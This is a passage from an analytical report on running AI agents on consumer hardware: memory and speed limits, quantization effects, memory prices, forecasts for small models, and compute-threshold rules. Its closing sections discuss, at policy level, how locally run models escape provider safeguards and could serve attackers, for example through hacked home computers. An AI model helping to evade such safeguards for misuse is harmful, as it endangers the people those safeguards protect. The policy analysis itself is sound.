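Muse Glimmer needs about 21.6 GB of memory, including its full context, the image encoder (1.4 GB) and a helper model that speeds up generation (1.6 GB), so it just fits on a 24 GB graphics card. Running four agents at once, each with a full context, would add 5.5 GB and require a 32 GB card.

### Generation speed

To generate a token, a dense model has to read all its parameters from memory. Its speed therefore can't exceed

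memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token,

where bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. The table compares this ceiling with measured speeds for one user. Meta measured Muse Glimmer on the first three devices, and ai-suka.pages.dev's *DFlash on RTX 3090* (2026) gives the speed of a 16 GB file of Qwen3.5-27B on the fourth. The bandwidths are the manufacturers' ratings for the fastest version of each chip.

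| Device | Bandwidth | Ceiling (tokens per second) | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 107 | 74.9 | 70% |
| Apple M5 Max | 614 GB/s | 37 | 26.6 | 73% |
| Apple M4 Max | 546 GB/s | 33 | 23.7 | 73% |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 936 GB/s | 59 | 37.7 | 64% |

Two-thirds of the ceiling is a reasonable estimate to plan with for models of this size. Smaller files usually reach a smaller share of their ceiling, because part of the work for each token doesn't depend on the number of bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 roughly halves the data to read and should nearly double the speed, but *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) found gains of only 64% on an M2 Pro, 38% on an RTX 4090 and 20% on an M3 Ultra. Long contexts also slow generation, because the model has to read the cache as well. In *NariQ* (Kim, 2026), a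 heavily compressed Qwen3.8-27B generated 89 tokens a second with 4,000 tokens of context and 71 with 64,000.

Software can get around the ceiling by producing several tokens each time it reads the parameters. In speculative decoding, a small model called a drafter proposes a block of tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Muse Glimmer's drafter proposes 16 at a time. On the RTX 5090, it raises the speed 3.1-fold, from 74.9 to 233.4 tokens a second, without changing the quality of the output. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports almost the same speed, 236, with different software. On the two Macs, the gain is only 1.5- to 1.8-fold, probably because checking a block takes much more arithmetic than generating one token and these chips have less spare computing capacity.

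Serving several requests together has a similar effect. LMSYS reached a total of 1,452 tokens a second on the same card, about six times the speed for one user. This helps an agent that can split its work into parallel parts, but not one that must wait for each result before taking the next step.

### The time for a 100-step task

The time a model spends on a task is

steps × tokens per step ÷ generation speed + tokens read ÷ reading speed.

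Suppose an agent starts with 8,000 tokens of instructions and takes 100 steps. At each step it generates 500 tokens, including its reasoning, and receives 700 tokens from a tool. It generates 50,000 tokens and reads 78,000, so its context ends at 128,000 tokens. That is a realistic size for serious software work. According to Kim, a task in the DeepSWE benchmark takes about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average, with a median context of 92,000 tokens.

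Reading is much faster than generating, because a model can process many input tokens at once. The table uses rough guesses of the reading speed, 3,000 tokens a second on the graphics card and 500 on the Macs, but reading makes up only a small part of the totals.

| Device | Minutes with the drafter | Minutes without it |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 4 | 12 |
| M5 Max | 19 | 34 |
| M4 Max | 25 | 38 |

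These times don't include the slowdown as the context grows or the time spent running tools, which can take longer than the model if the agent has to run a large test suite.

The reading time stays short only if the harness keeps the cache between steps. If the model had to reread the entire history at every step, it would read 6.7 million tokens in total instead of 78,000. That would take 37 minutes on the graphics card and almost four hours on a Mac. A change near the start of the prompt, such as an updated clock time, can cause this because the model has to process everything after the change again.

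How long the model reasons matters just as much. Simon Willison, a software developer, ran Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop and found that its default setting led to "spectacular over-thinking". If the model generated 2,000 tokens per step instead of 500, the M5 Max would need over an hour for the task even with the drafter. The harness would also have to discard old reasoning to stay within the context limit.

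### Trading memory for speed

A mixture-of-experts model reads only its active parameters for each token, so it can run much faster than a dense model of the same total size. At 4.8 bits per parameter, a dense 30B model and a 30B-A3B model both take up 18 GB. On a laptop with a memory bandwidth of 150 GB/s, the dense model can generate at most 8 tokens a second and the 30B-A3B model at most 83. The developer who tested three sizes of Gemma 4 on a MacBook found that the 26B-A4B model generated text fastest, although its file was three times the size of the smallest model's.

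The same trade lets a desktop with plenty of slow memory run models that are too large for any consumer graphics card. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 273 GB/s. Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 (118B-A8B) would take up about 71 GB of it, four times as much as Muse Glimmer, but would read only 4.8 GB per token. It could generate at most 57 tokens a second, compared with 16 for Muse Glimmer.

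Measured speeds for mixture-of-experts models are likely to fall further below the ceiling, because fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the short time spent on each token. Drafters also tend to speed these models up less, because the tokens in a block may use different experts, so the model has to read more parameters to check the block.

### What quantization costs an agent

All these figures assume compression to about 4 bits. An agent could lose more accuracy than Meta's average suggests, because a slightly worse choice at one step affects all the later ones. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested compressed models on twelve agentic tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises its 4-bit results as a drop of 1% to 3% on tool use and planning workflows, but 10% to 15% on real-world applications.

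A later and more detailed study, *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss in final scores but a large rise in errors during the tasks. It tested six Gemma and Qwen models between 9B and 35B on simulated customer service, with 114 tasks each for retail and telecoms. None of the ten combinations of model and domain showed a significant change in score between 16 and 4 bits. But for Gemma 4 31B on telecoms, the share of tool calls that were to tools the agent didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were real tools that only the customer could use, such as the switch for airplane mode. The 16-bit model made the same mistakes, but less often.

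The score fell only slightly, from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task and the compressed model recovered from failures just as often as the original. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew to 16.7 points. The stricter limit matters for tasks such as issuing refunds, where a company can't allow an agent ten errors per customer. However, they calculated the gap from existing runs, and an agent actually limited to two failed calls might behave differently.

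Qwen3.6-27B made almost no such errors at either 16 bits (0.4% of calls) or 4 bits (0.5%), so a developer can get a rough warning by counting a model's errors before compressing it. But Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which started at about the same high rate as the 31B model, showed no significant increase. When the harness responded to each failed call by repeating the list of available tools, the compressed 31B model's invalid calls fell from 1,646 to 82 and its score rose to 71.3%. The telecoms models showed no increase in these errors at 8 bits.

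Compression can also change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave older coding models competition problems and a tool for running their code. At 16 bits, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 17 problems without using the tool and 10 with it. One 4-bit version solved none without the tool and 25 with it. The study found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any model, but the problems were too hard for it to rule one out. Even the 32B model's drop from 13.9% to 10.7%, a loss of nearly a quarter of its successes, was not significant.

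Below 4 bits, the compression method matters more than the number of bits. Kim collected results for Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE and added tests of a new method, NariQ. The table shows how many tasks each version solved, as a share of the number the 16-bit model solved in the same harness.

| Bits per parameter | Method | Tasks solved, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4.16 | Unsloth | 90% |
| 3.80 | Unsloth | 93% |
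| 3.00 | GSQ-RCO | 63% |
| 3.00 | NariQ | 107% |
| 2.50 | Unsloth | 54% |
| 2.50 | NariQ | 105% |
| 2.00 | NariQ | 75% |

The 3-bit GSQ-RCO version had looked almost as good as the original on single questions, scoring 96.9% on a maths competition compared with 97.7%. Many compression methods use short passages of web text to decide which errors matter. NariQ instead uses recordings of the model working as an agent and counts only errors in the tokens the model wrote, not in the files and tool results it read.

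Kim's company developed NariQ, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests. Each version tried each of 113 tasks once. The 16-, 3- and 2.5-bit versions completed 44, 47 and 46 tasks, which is too close to rank them. The other methods also ran in a different harness. If the result holds up, a capable 27B model shrinks from about 17 GB to between 8.4 and 10.1 GB, small enough to run on many more machines.

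Smaller models may tolerate less compression. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, compressed three models of 7B to 11B parameters with standard methods and tested them on tool use in Polish. When compression went from 3 bits to 2, their success rates fell from 72% to 4%, from 46% to 15% and from 22% to 2%. The best of them mostly made up an answer at the first step instead of calling a tool.

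Individual runs are a poor guide to the hardware a model needs, because a small change can make an agent either succeed or fail. In *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced one action of a 4-bit agent with the one the 16-bit model would have chosen. This changed the outcome of 15% to 21% of tasks, but about as many went from success to failure as from failure to success. Swapping in an action from a second 4-bit version changed about as many outcomes. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) found that the wording of the prompt alone could determine whether the 8-bit or the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B recovered better from tool failures.

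Users disagree about whether compression makes local models loop, which is a reason for caution about their reports. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026), Alex Ellis, who runs a small software company, calls infinite loops and hallucinations the worst trait of local Qwen models and writes that they show up most when the model is compressed to fit a consumer graphics card. Such loops would waste many of an agent's steps. But another user, in *How I Run Local LLMs for Coding (and Why the Quant Matters)*, traced repetition loops in a 27B model to a missing setting in the program that picks each token, and blamed compression only for corrupted output. Without a controlled test, it is hard to tell which cause is more common.

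### Four tiers of ordinary hardware

The table gives estimates of the largest model that each type of device can run at 20 tokens a second, the speed at which the 100-step task takes about 45 minutes to an hour. The estimates assume 4.8 bits per parameter, two-thirds of the speed ceiling and no drafter. They allow about 5 GB for the model on a phone with 12 GB of memory, 10 GB on the laptop, 18 to 24 GB on the graphics card and 100 GB on the desktop. The rest of the memory is for the context and other programs.

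| Device | Price in late 2026 | Bandwidth | Largest dense model | Largest mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | about $1,200 | about 75 GB/s | 4B | 8B, up to 4B active |
| Laptop with 16 GB | roughly $1,000 to $1,500 | about 150 GB/s | 8B | 16B, up to 8B active |
| Graphics card with 24 to 32 GB | about $4,900 for an RTX 5090 | 936 to 1,792 GB/s | 30B to 40B | 30B to 40B |
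| Desktop with 128 GB of shared memory | probably over $4,000 | about 273 GB/s | 15B | 165B, up to 15B active |

The laptop and desktop prices are estimates. The DGX Spark launched at $3,999 in October 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. The graphics card's limits are close to the 28B and 40B parameters that Epoch AI used in 2025.

Speed limits dense models more than memory does on all the hardware except the graphics card. With NariQ at 3 bits, Qwen3.8-27B takes up 10.1 GB and would fit on the 16 GB laptop with little room for a long context. At 150 GB/s of memory bandwidth, it would generate about 10 tokens a second, so the 100-step task would take about an hour and a half. A drafter or an equally well-compressed mixture-of-experts model would help, but Kim tested neither.

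More memory doesn't make a machine faster. The 128 GB desktop would run Muse Glimmer at about 11 tokens a second, a seventh of the RTX 5090's speed. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) found the RTX 5090 up to three times as fast as Apple's chips for models that fit in the card's memory, but Apple's machines could run 4-bit models with 70 to 80 billion parameters. Some machines offer a degree of both memory and speed. A MacBook Pro with an M5 Max and 128 GB has more than twice the DGX Spark's memory bandwidth, but it costs much more than an ordinary laptop.

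There seem to be no good public figures for how many people own each type of device. Valve's monthly survey of Steam users covers only computers that people use for games, and sales figures rarely separate laptops by memory. Phones and 16 GB laptops are certainly far more common than the other two, so far fewer people can run an agent that needs more than about 8B dense parameters.

### The memory shortage

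For decades, computer memory became cheaper almost every year, so a forecaster could expect the same budget to cover the memory for a larger model over time. In 2026, prices rose instead. According to The National's *AI has developed a memory problem* (2026), one 32 GB memory kit went from $52 in June 2025 to $250 in September 2026. At those prices, the memory needed to hold Muse Glimmer's 16.8 GB file rose from $27 to $131, and 128 GB rose from about $210 to $1,000.

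Other measures also show prices rising, though by different amounts. In September, a laptop maker said that the memory modules it buys cost six times as much as a year earlier (Morales, 2026, *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months*). Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, reports that the price of a basic chip slightly more than doubled and set its nineteenth monthly record in a row.

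Graphics cards show the same break. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* gives the RTX 5090's retail price as $4,920, although its wording could also mean $4,920 above the launch price. The table uses the lower price, $4,920, and compares it with official launch prices, without adjusting for inflation.

| Card and date | Price | Memory per $1,000 | Bandwidth per $1,000 |
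|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, September 2020 | $1,499 | 16.0 GB | 624 GB/s |
| RTX 5090, January 2025 | $1,999 | 16.0 GB | 896 GB/s |
| RTX 5090, November 2026 | $4,920 | 6.5 GB | 364 GB/s |

Even before the shortage, memory per dollar on Nvidia's best consumer cards hadn't improved in more than four years, and bandwidth per dollar had risen by less than half. Both are now well below their 2020 levels.

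The cause is demand from AI data centres. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of the main type of memory chip, but they earn more from high-bandwidth memory for data centres, which is made on the same production lines. Engadget cites a projection that data centres will take about 70% of this year's supply. Computer makers have also cut back what they offer. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), Apple withdrew the Mac Studio versions with 128 GB or more of memory, leaving 96 GB as the maximum. But in June Nvidia announced RTX Spark, a chip for laptops and small desktops with up to 128 GB.

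Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the memory chip shortage should last at least until new factories open in 2028, and that SK Hynix expects it to continue through 2030. Apple has already raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500. Buyers have responded by putting off purchases, and PC shipments have fallen.

Chips are still improving, but slowly. Muse Glimmer runs 12% faster on the M5 Max than on the M4 Max when neither uses the drafter, and 33% faster when both do. *BaseRT* (2026) explains that ordinary generation depends on memory bandwidth, so the M5's new units for AI arithmetic don't speed it up. Those units may be why the drafter helps more on the newer chip.

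Hardware prices are slowing the spread of local agents among people who would need to buy a machine now. The price of The National's memory kit rose 4.8-fold in 15 months. To keep the cost of memory for a given ability constant, the required model size would have had to halve every 6.6 months, which is close to several of the estimates for how fast it falls. Rising prices may therefore have cancelled most of the savings from smaller models on memory, though memory is only part of a computer's cost. People who already own a suitable machine are not affected by the price rise, and they gain from every smaller model, better compression method and faster drafter. Until prices fall, local agents will probably spread mainly on computers and phones that people already have.

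## Forecasting when ordinary hardware can host a given agent

A graphics card with 32 GB of memory can run a compressed model of up to about 40B parameters. Predicting when that card can host a given agent therefore means predicting when a model of that size will be competent enough to run the agent. One simple method starts from how far small models trail the best ones, and the other starts from how fast the required size falls. The two methods can give dates more than a year apart, so a forecast should be precise enough that someone can later check which method was closer.

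### A forecast that someone can check

A forecast needs to name the tasks, the pass mark, the device, its price, a time limit and a judge. For example:

> By 31 December 2027, an open-weight model running entirely on one computer with a single 32 GB graphics card, sold new for at most $5,000, will complete at least half of 100 unpublished software tasks that each take a skilled person four to six hours. The model gets one attempt and eight hours per task. An organisation with no stake in the model runs the test.

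The forecaster then adds a probability, such as 65%, so that others can score a series of forecasts. The forecast should also specify whether the measured success rate or the lower end of its confidence interval has to reach the pass mark. In this example, using the lower end is stricter and would require 60 successes out of 100.

The price cap in a forecast matters because hardware prices can change faster than models do. In August 2025, Epoch AI described the RTX 5090 as costing under $2,500. The card now costs about $4,900, so a forecast with a $2,500 cap would fail even if a suitable model existed. The number of attempts allowed also matters, because a model that succeeds half the time would succeed 87.5% of the time with three independent attempts and a perfect checker.

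Without a time limit, a model could count as capable even if it is too slow to use. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, took several minutes on its default reasoning setting to produce an animated circle that Willison hadn't asked for.

It is easy to overlook who will decide whether a forecast was right. METR, whose time horizons are the best-known measure of how well models do long agent tasks, moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others had been far from the frontier when they came out. Small models nearly always are, so a forecast that depends on METR measuring one may never be resolved.

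### Two routes to a date

The lag route takes the date when the best model of any size reached the competence and adds the usual lag for small models:

date = date of the first model to reach it + lag.

The size route starts from the smallest open-weight model that has the competence now, with N₀ parameters. If the device can hold N₁ parameters and the required size halves every H months, the wait is

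months = H × log₂(N₀/N₁).

Shrinking from 1,000B to 40B parameters is a 25-fold reduction, or 4.64 halvings. That takes about 12 months with a halving time of 2.5 months, 16 months with the densing law's 3.5 months, and 28 months with 6 months, a halving time closer to the estimates based on training compute.

Devices with more memory shorten the wait. If the size that fits on the device doubles every D months, the formula becomes

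months = log₂(N₀/N₁) ÷ (1/H + 1/D).

With H at 3.5 months and D at 25 months, the wait falls from 16 months to 14. But memory on consumer graphics cards has grown much more slowly. Nvidia's best card went from 24 GB in September 2020 to 32 GB in January 2025, a doubling time of about ten years. Growth at that rate shortens the 16-month wait by less than half a month. Better compression could help more. If a 3-bit model worked as well as a 4.8-bit one, the card could hold 1.6 times as many parameters, which would give a one-time reduction of 2.4 months at the densing law's rate.

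### A five-hour time horizon on one graphics card

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, meaning it completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The table applies the lag route with three lags.

| Basis for the lag | Lag | Date for a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own scores on agent benchmarks | 5 to 8 months | April to July 2026 |
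| Epoch AI's estimate for one graphics card | 6 to 12 months | May to November 2026 |
| The same, plus four months for private tests | 10 to 16 months | September 2026 to March 2027 |

The extra four months come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. It finds open-weight models of any size 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The last row is probably the most realistic for long tasks. Even Kimi K2 Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, trailed by over eight months on METR's tasks, and a small model would still have to catch up with Kimi.

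Choosing N₀ for the size route is difficult because METR has not published a five-hour horizon for any open-weight model. A likely candidate is GLM-5.2, a 744B-parameter model that Zhipu AI released in June 2026. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, it led all models on PostTrainBench, a test of long-running agentic coding. Another candidate is Poolside's Laguna S 2.1, which has 118B parameters and was trained to persist. The table gives the dates when a 40B model would match each one.

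| Starting model | Halving every 2.5 months | Every 3.5 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 744B, June 2026 | May 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| Laguna S 2.1, 118B, July 2026 | November 2026 | January 2027 | May 2027 |

If GLM-5.2 is the starting point, the size route gives a date 2 to 16 months after the lag route's latest date.

The two routes disagree mainly because N₀ is only an upper bound on the size needed. Developers choose a large model's size for many reasons, and a much smaller model might already have been able to do the same work if someone had trained it. In some past cases, the size route has predicted dates that were too late. Epoch AI's data list GPT-4, from June 2023, with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters and a rating of 1,275 on LM Arena. At the densing law's rate, a 27B model would have matched that rating in about March 2025. Gemma 2 27B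 matched it in June 2024.

Alibaba's models are a more extreme example. Crawford lists six coding-agent benchmarks on which Qwen3.6-27B beat Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, including SkillsBench, where the score rose from 30.0 to 48.2. The size route predicts a wait of almost 14 months, but Alibaba released the smaller model within about three months. The gap is partly because total parameters overstate what a mixture-of-experts model can do. A rough rule is that such a model is equivalent to a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameters. By that rule, GLM-5.2, with 40B active parameters, is equivalent to a dense model of about 173B, and the middle date in the table moves from September to January 2027.

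The lag route tends to err in the other direction because it relies on small models' benchmark scores, which probably overstate how well those models handle long, unfamiliar work. For example, Kimchi, an AI vendor, gives a SWE-bench Verified score of 80.2% for Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. Qwen3.6-27B, which is a thirty-seventh the size, scored 77.2%. That three-point difference is little help in judging which model could work alone for hours.

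### What small models do now

By late 2026, small models had matched Claude Opus 4.5 on some tests. Qwen3.6-27B did so in April on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On DeepSWE, where an average task takes about 150 tool calls, Qwen3.8-27B completed 44 of 113 tasks (39%) in Kim's tests, almost the same as Laguna S 2.1's 40%, though the harnesses differed. If Laguna has a five-hour horizon, Qwen3.8-27B may have one too, in which case a small model has already reached that horizon, though no one has confirmed it.

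People who use these models describe more modest abilities. Georgi Gerganov, who created the llama.cpp software for running models locally, used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for six weeks. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he calls it very capable and helpful, but says he uses it for "small mundane tasks". In a comment on *How far behind are open models?*, a user with access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B writes that the smaller model "forces tight supervision". An agent that needs close supervision is not doing five-hour tasks alone, even half the time. However, both comments are anecdotal and concern the older Qwen model.

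A reasonable 80% range for the arrival of the first small model with a five-hour horizon is late 2026 to mid-2028, with an even chance by about mid-2027. The early end is based on the lag route and the DeepSWE result, and the late end on GLM-5.2 and a slow halving time. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can run a dense model of about 8B parameters. Reaching that size takes another 2.3 halvings, which adds 6 to 14 months.

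### The same forecast at 80%

An 80% pass mark could refer to two different forecasts. One is when a model will match Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, which was only 27 minutes. The lag route gives the same dates as before because it starts from the same date. In November 2025, large open-weight models were already closer to Opus 4.5 on this measure than on the 50% horizon. But in the study by Khanal and colleagues, the older Qwen3 30B passed only 76% of tasks that take a person under five minutes, so small models were further from matching it.

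The other forecast is for completing five-hour tasks 80% of the time. If errors were equally likely throughout a task, a model that succeeds half the time would have to make about two-thirds fewer errors to succeed 80% of the time. Five hours is 11 times Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon. If the best models' 80% horizon doubles every four to six months, it will reach five hours between January and August 2027. Adding a lag of 10 to 16 months gives November 2027 to December 2028 for a small model. The size route can't provide a second estimate yet because there is no N₀ until an open-weight model can complete five-hour tasks 80% of the time.

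The 80% date is more useful for a company that needs reliable work, and it is about a year later than the 50% date. The company may not have to wait that long if it has a good checker and can easily retry failed attempts.

### Published forecasts and how they have done

In the first version of *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) combined their estimate that capability density doubles every 3.3 months with an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At the combined rate, the effective size of the largest model that a chip of a given price can run would double every 88 days, or grow about 18-fold a year. They concluded that phones and PCs would soon run high-quality models efficiently.

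The hardware part of this forecast has been wrong for people buying graphics cards. On the 2.1-year trend, a dollar should have bought about 80% more computing power in November 2026 than in January 2025, but for someone buying an RTX 5090, it bought about 59% less. Most of the predicted growth came from density, though, so if density kept growing as predicted, effective size per dollar still rose more than sevenfold a year.

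Xiao and colleagues expected density to keep growing "for a considerable period" because the economic rewards attract investment, and thought that AI systems able to do research could speed up that growth. Those rewards give developers a reason to keep trying, but they don't determine how far a model can shrink. Li attributes the gains in density to better use of the parameters that handle language and procedures, with no improvement in how efficiently models store facts. By Li's estimate, going from 1,000B to 40B parameters lowers scores on questions about obscure facts by about 21 percentage points, regardless of when the model was released. For an agent that needs such knowledge and has no search tool, shrinking the model may never be enough to let it run on a small device.

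In mid-2026, Ahmad Osman, who founded the local-AI company Osmantic, predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) that a single RTX 5090 with 32 GB would run a model equivalent to GLM-5.2 within roughly 18 months, by late 2027. He called this conservative and later gave the figure as 17 months, citing the densing law. The size route gives 17 months for a fall from 744B to 27B parameters if the halving time is 3.5 months. If the halving time is 6 months, the same fall would take until late 2028.

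Osman's forecast specifies a device and a date, but no tasks, pass mark, price, time limit or judge. SWE-Bench Pro scores allow a rough early check. DeepInfra, which sells access to models on its servers, reports 62.1% for GLM-5.2. Among small models, Muse Glimmer scores 51.2%, and Qwen3.6-27B scores 50.2% or 53.5%, depending on the source. Small models therefore had to gain about 9 to 12 points in the remaining year to match GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's overall score on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, so a lag of 6 to 16 months would put an equivalent small model between September 2026 and July 2027. The forecast will probably come true on public benchmarks, but its chances are closer to even on long private tasks.

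The deadline for one of his earlier forecasts has already passed. In December 2025, he predicted that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run locally on one RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. He says this happened by March 2026, but doesn't name the model or a test. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3.5-397B scored 52.5%, below Claude Opus 4.5, and it is too large for that card even at 4 bits. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits easily, matched Claude Opus 4.5 in April. The forecast was therefore about a month early on that benchmark, and it remains unproven for long tasks.

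If the lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI estimated for small models in 2025 held, one released in early 2026 should have matched the best models of 2025. Qwen3.5 Flash did, with a lag of 11 months on the Capabilities Index. Scher's and Shah's forecasts about training compute came due on 29 September 2026, but neither of them seems to have published a result, and the index they used has since changed. Forecasting platforms don't seem to have a question about agents on ordinary hardware, so there is no large set of independent forecasts for comparison.

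### What would break the extrapolation

Higher memory prices delay the date for people with a fixed budget. About $2,000 bought a 32 GB card in January 2025. At today's price per gigabyte, the same amount buys 13 GB, enough for a model of about 16B parameters. The required model size then has to halve another 1.3 times, which takes 3 to 8 months.

Fewer open releases could cause a longer delay. Both routes assume that Alibaba, Google, Meta and others will keep publishing small models. If they stopped, nobody could download a better model, even if the companies had one. Even Osman, an enthusiast, doesn't take the supply for granted, arguing that open models will need both new licences that let developers earn money and companies that buy their own hardware.

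The largest open-weight models are also getting bigger. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. If a new competence first appears in open models at 2.8 trillion parameters instead of one trillion, the size route takes 4 to 9 months longer.

Losing access to closed teacher models would also push the dates back by about four months or more, and the delay would probably be longest for long tasks.

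Finally, the size needed for long tasks may fall more slowly than the size needed for short ones. All the halving times used here come from exams, short tool use or training compute, and AgentFloor gave no halving time for long plans. If the size needed for five-hour tasks halved only once a year, a 40B model would not match GLM-5.2 until about September 2030. This rate is the largest uncertainty in the forecast and the easiest to reduce, by running two generations of small models, such as Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.8-27B, on the same set of long tasks.

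### Efficiency helps the largest developers too

When a competence reaches ordinary hardware, the best models have usually moved on. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys a training budget of b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the hardware available. That budget produces a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the algorithms. Together,

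p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Hardware and algorithms both improve, so p rises over time for any given i. Pilz and colleagues divide the result into two effects. Through the access effect, a given performance costs less to reach. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, a given investment reaches a higher performance.

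Suppose a large company, a smaller company and a hobbyist each keep their spending fixed. The large company reaches a new capability X first. By the time the smaller company can train a model with X, the large one has reached a newer capability Y, and by the time the hobbyist gets X, the smaller company may have Y. All three gain capabilities over time, but their order stays the same.

The model concerns training cost, but both effects have a counterpart in model size. The size needed for a five-hour horizon falls, and the best model of any given size improves. If small models reach the five-hour horizon 12 to 18 months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the best models' horizon doubles every four to six months, the best models will by then have a horizon 4 to 23 times as long.

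Pilz and colleagues first assume that investment stays constant, everyone benefits equally from new methods, and people use only models they trained themselves. Relaxing the first two assumptions tends to widen large developers' lead, because they have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, and because some methods help mainly at large scale. Relaxing the third matters most for local agents, because when a developer releases a model's weights, everyone with suitable hardware gets its capabilities at once, however much the training cost.

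The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects the lead to shrink. It argues that each extra dollar of training compute improves a model less than the last, so "meek" models, trained with modest resources, will approach the best ones. Pilz and colleagues accept that this can happen when performance nears a ceiling or returns diminish quickly. They disagree with the Initiative about how soon extra performance stops being useful, which depends on the task. An airline gains little from a better model once a small one rebooks flights correctly 99% of the time, but in a contest such as attacking and defending computer networks, the better model can stay valuable however good both are.

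### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act, for example, has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose "systemic risks". The access effect weakens such rules over time. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training a dense 27B model on 30 trillion tokens takes 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the threshold. A model with a five-hour horizon could therefore run on a home computer without its training having reached the threshold. This estimate excludes the compute used to train a teacher model, though a rule could count it.

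Lowering the threshold would bring many more models under the rules. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ operations. Even a fixed threshold will cover more models over time, because training runs keep growing. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. Regulators could raise the threshold, but then the rules would no longer cover some models with capabilities that once seemed dangerous.

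Compute thresholds still help find dangerous capabilities early. If Pilz and colleagues are right, most of these capabilities will appear first in the models of a few large developers, and governments can require those developers to test for them and report what they find. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein structures, is one exception. It took only 10²⁰ operations to train, about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's discovery and its wide spread the critical period. By the estimates above, this period lasts about 10 to 16 months for long agent tasks on a consumer graphics card, and less for a group that can run the largest open-weight models.

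### Safeguards that depend on a provider

A provider's safeguards, such as refusing requests and closing accounts, protect against a capability only while people need the provider to get it. Osman sees the loss of this control as an advantage because nobody can withdraw a model its user owns or make it refuse a request.

Pilz and colleagues suggest using the critical period to prepare defences that don't depend on control of the model. Large developers can use their better models to find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Governments can restrict other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work best where defenders benefit from a better model. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour attackers, since even a very good model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one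 designed. In such cases, they think governments may have to limit the spread of the capability itself.

Some uses will still need a data centre even when each agent fits on a home computer. In the 2025 version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues point out that computing power also determines how many copies of a model someone can run. A 32 GB card can hold Muse Glimmer with four full contexts, so running 10,000 agents with long histories would take about 2,500 cards. At current prices, the cards would cost around $12 million, not counting the computers or electricity. A government that monitors large computing clusters could notice an operation of this size, and a large developer could run far more agents for defence.

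This argument is strongest for harms that depend on volume, such as flooding a country with fake messages. It is much weaker for harms that one agent could cause in a few days, such as breaking into a single company's network. An attacker could also spread the work across thousands of hacked home computers, which becomes easier as more of those computers can run a capable model.
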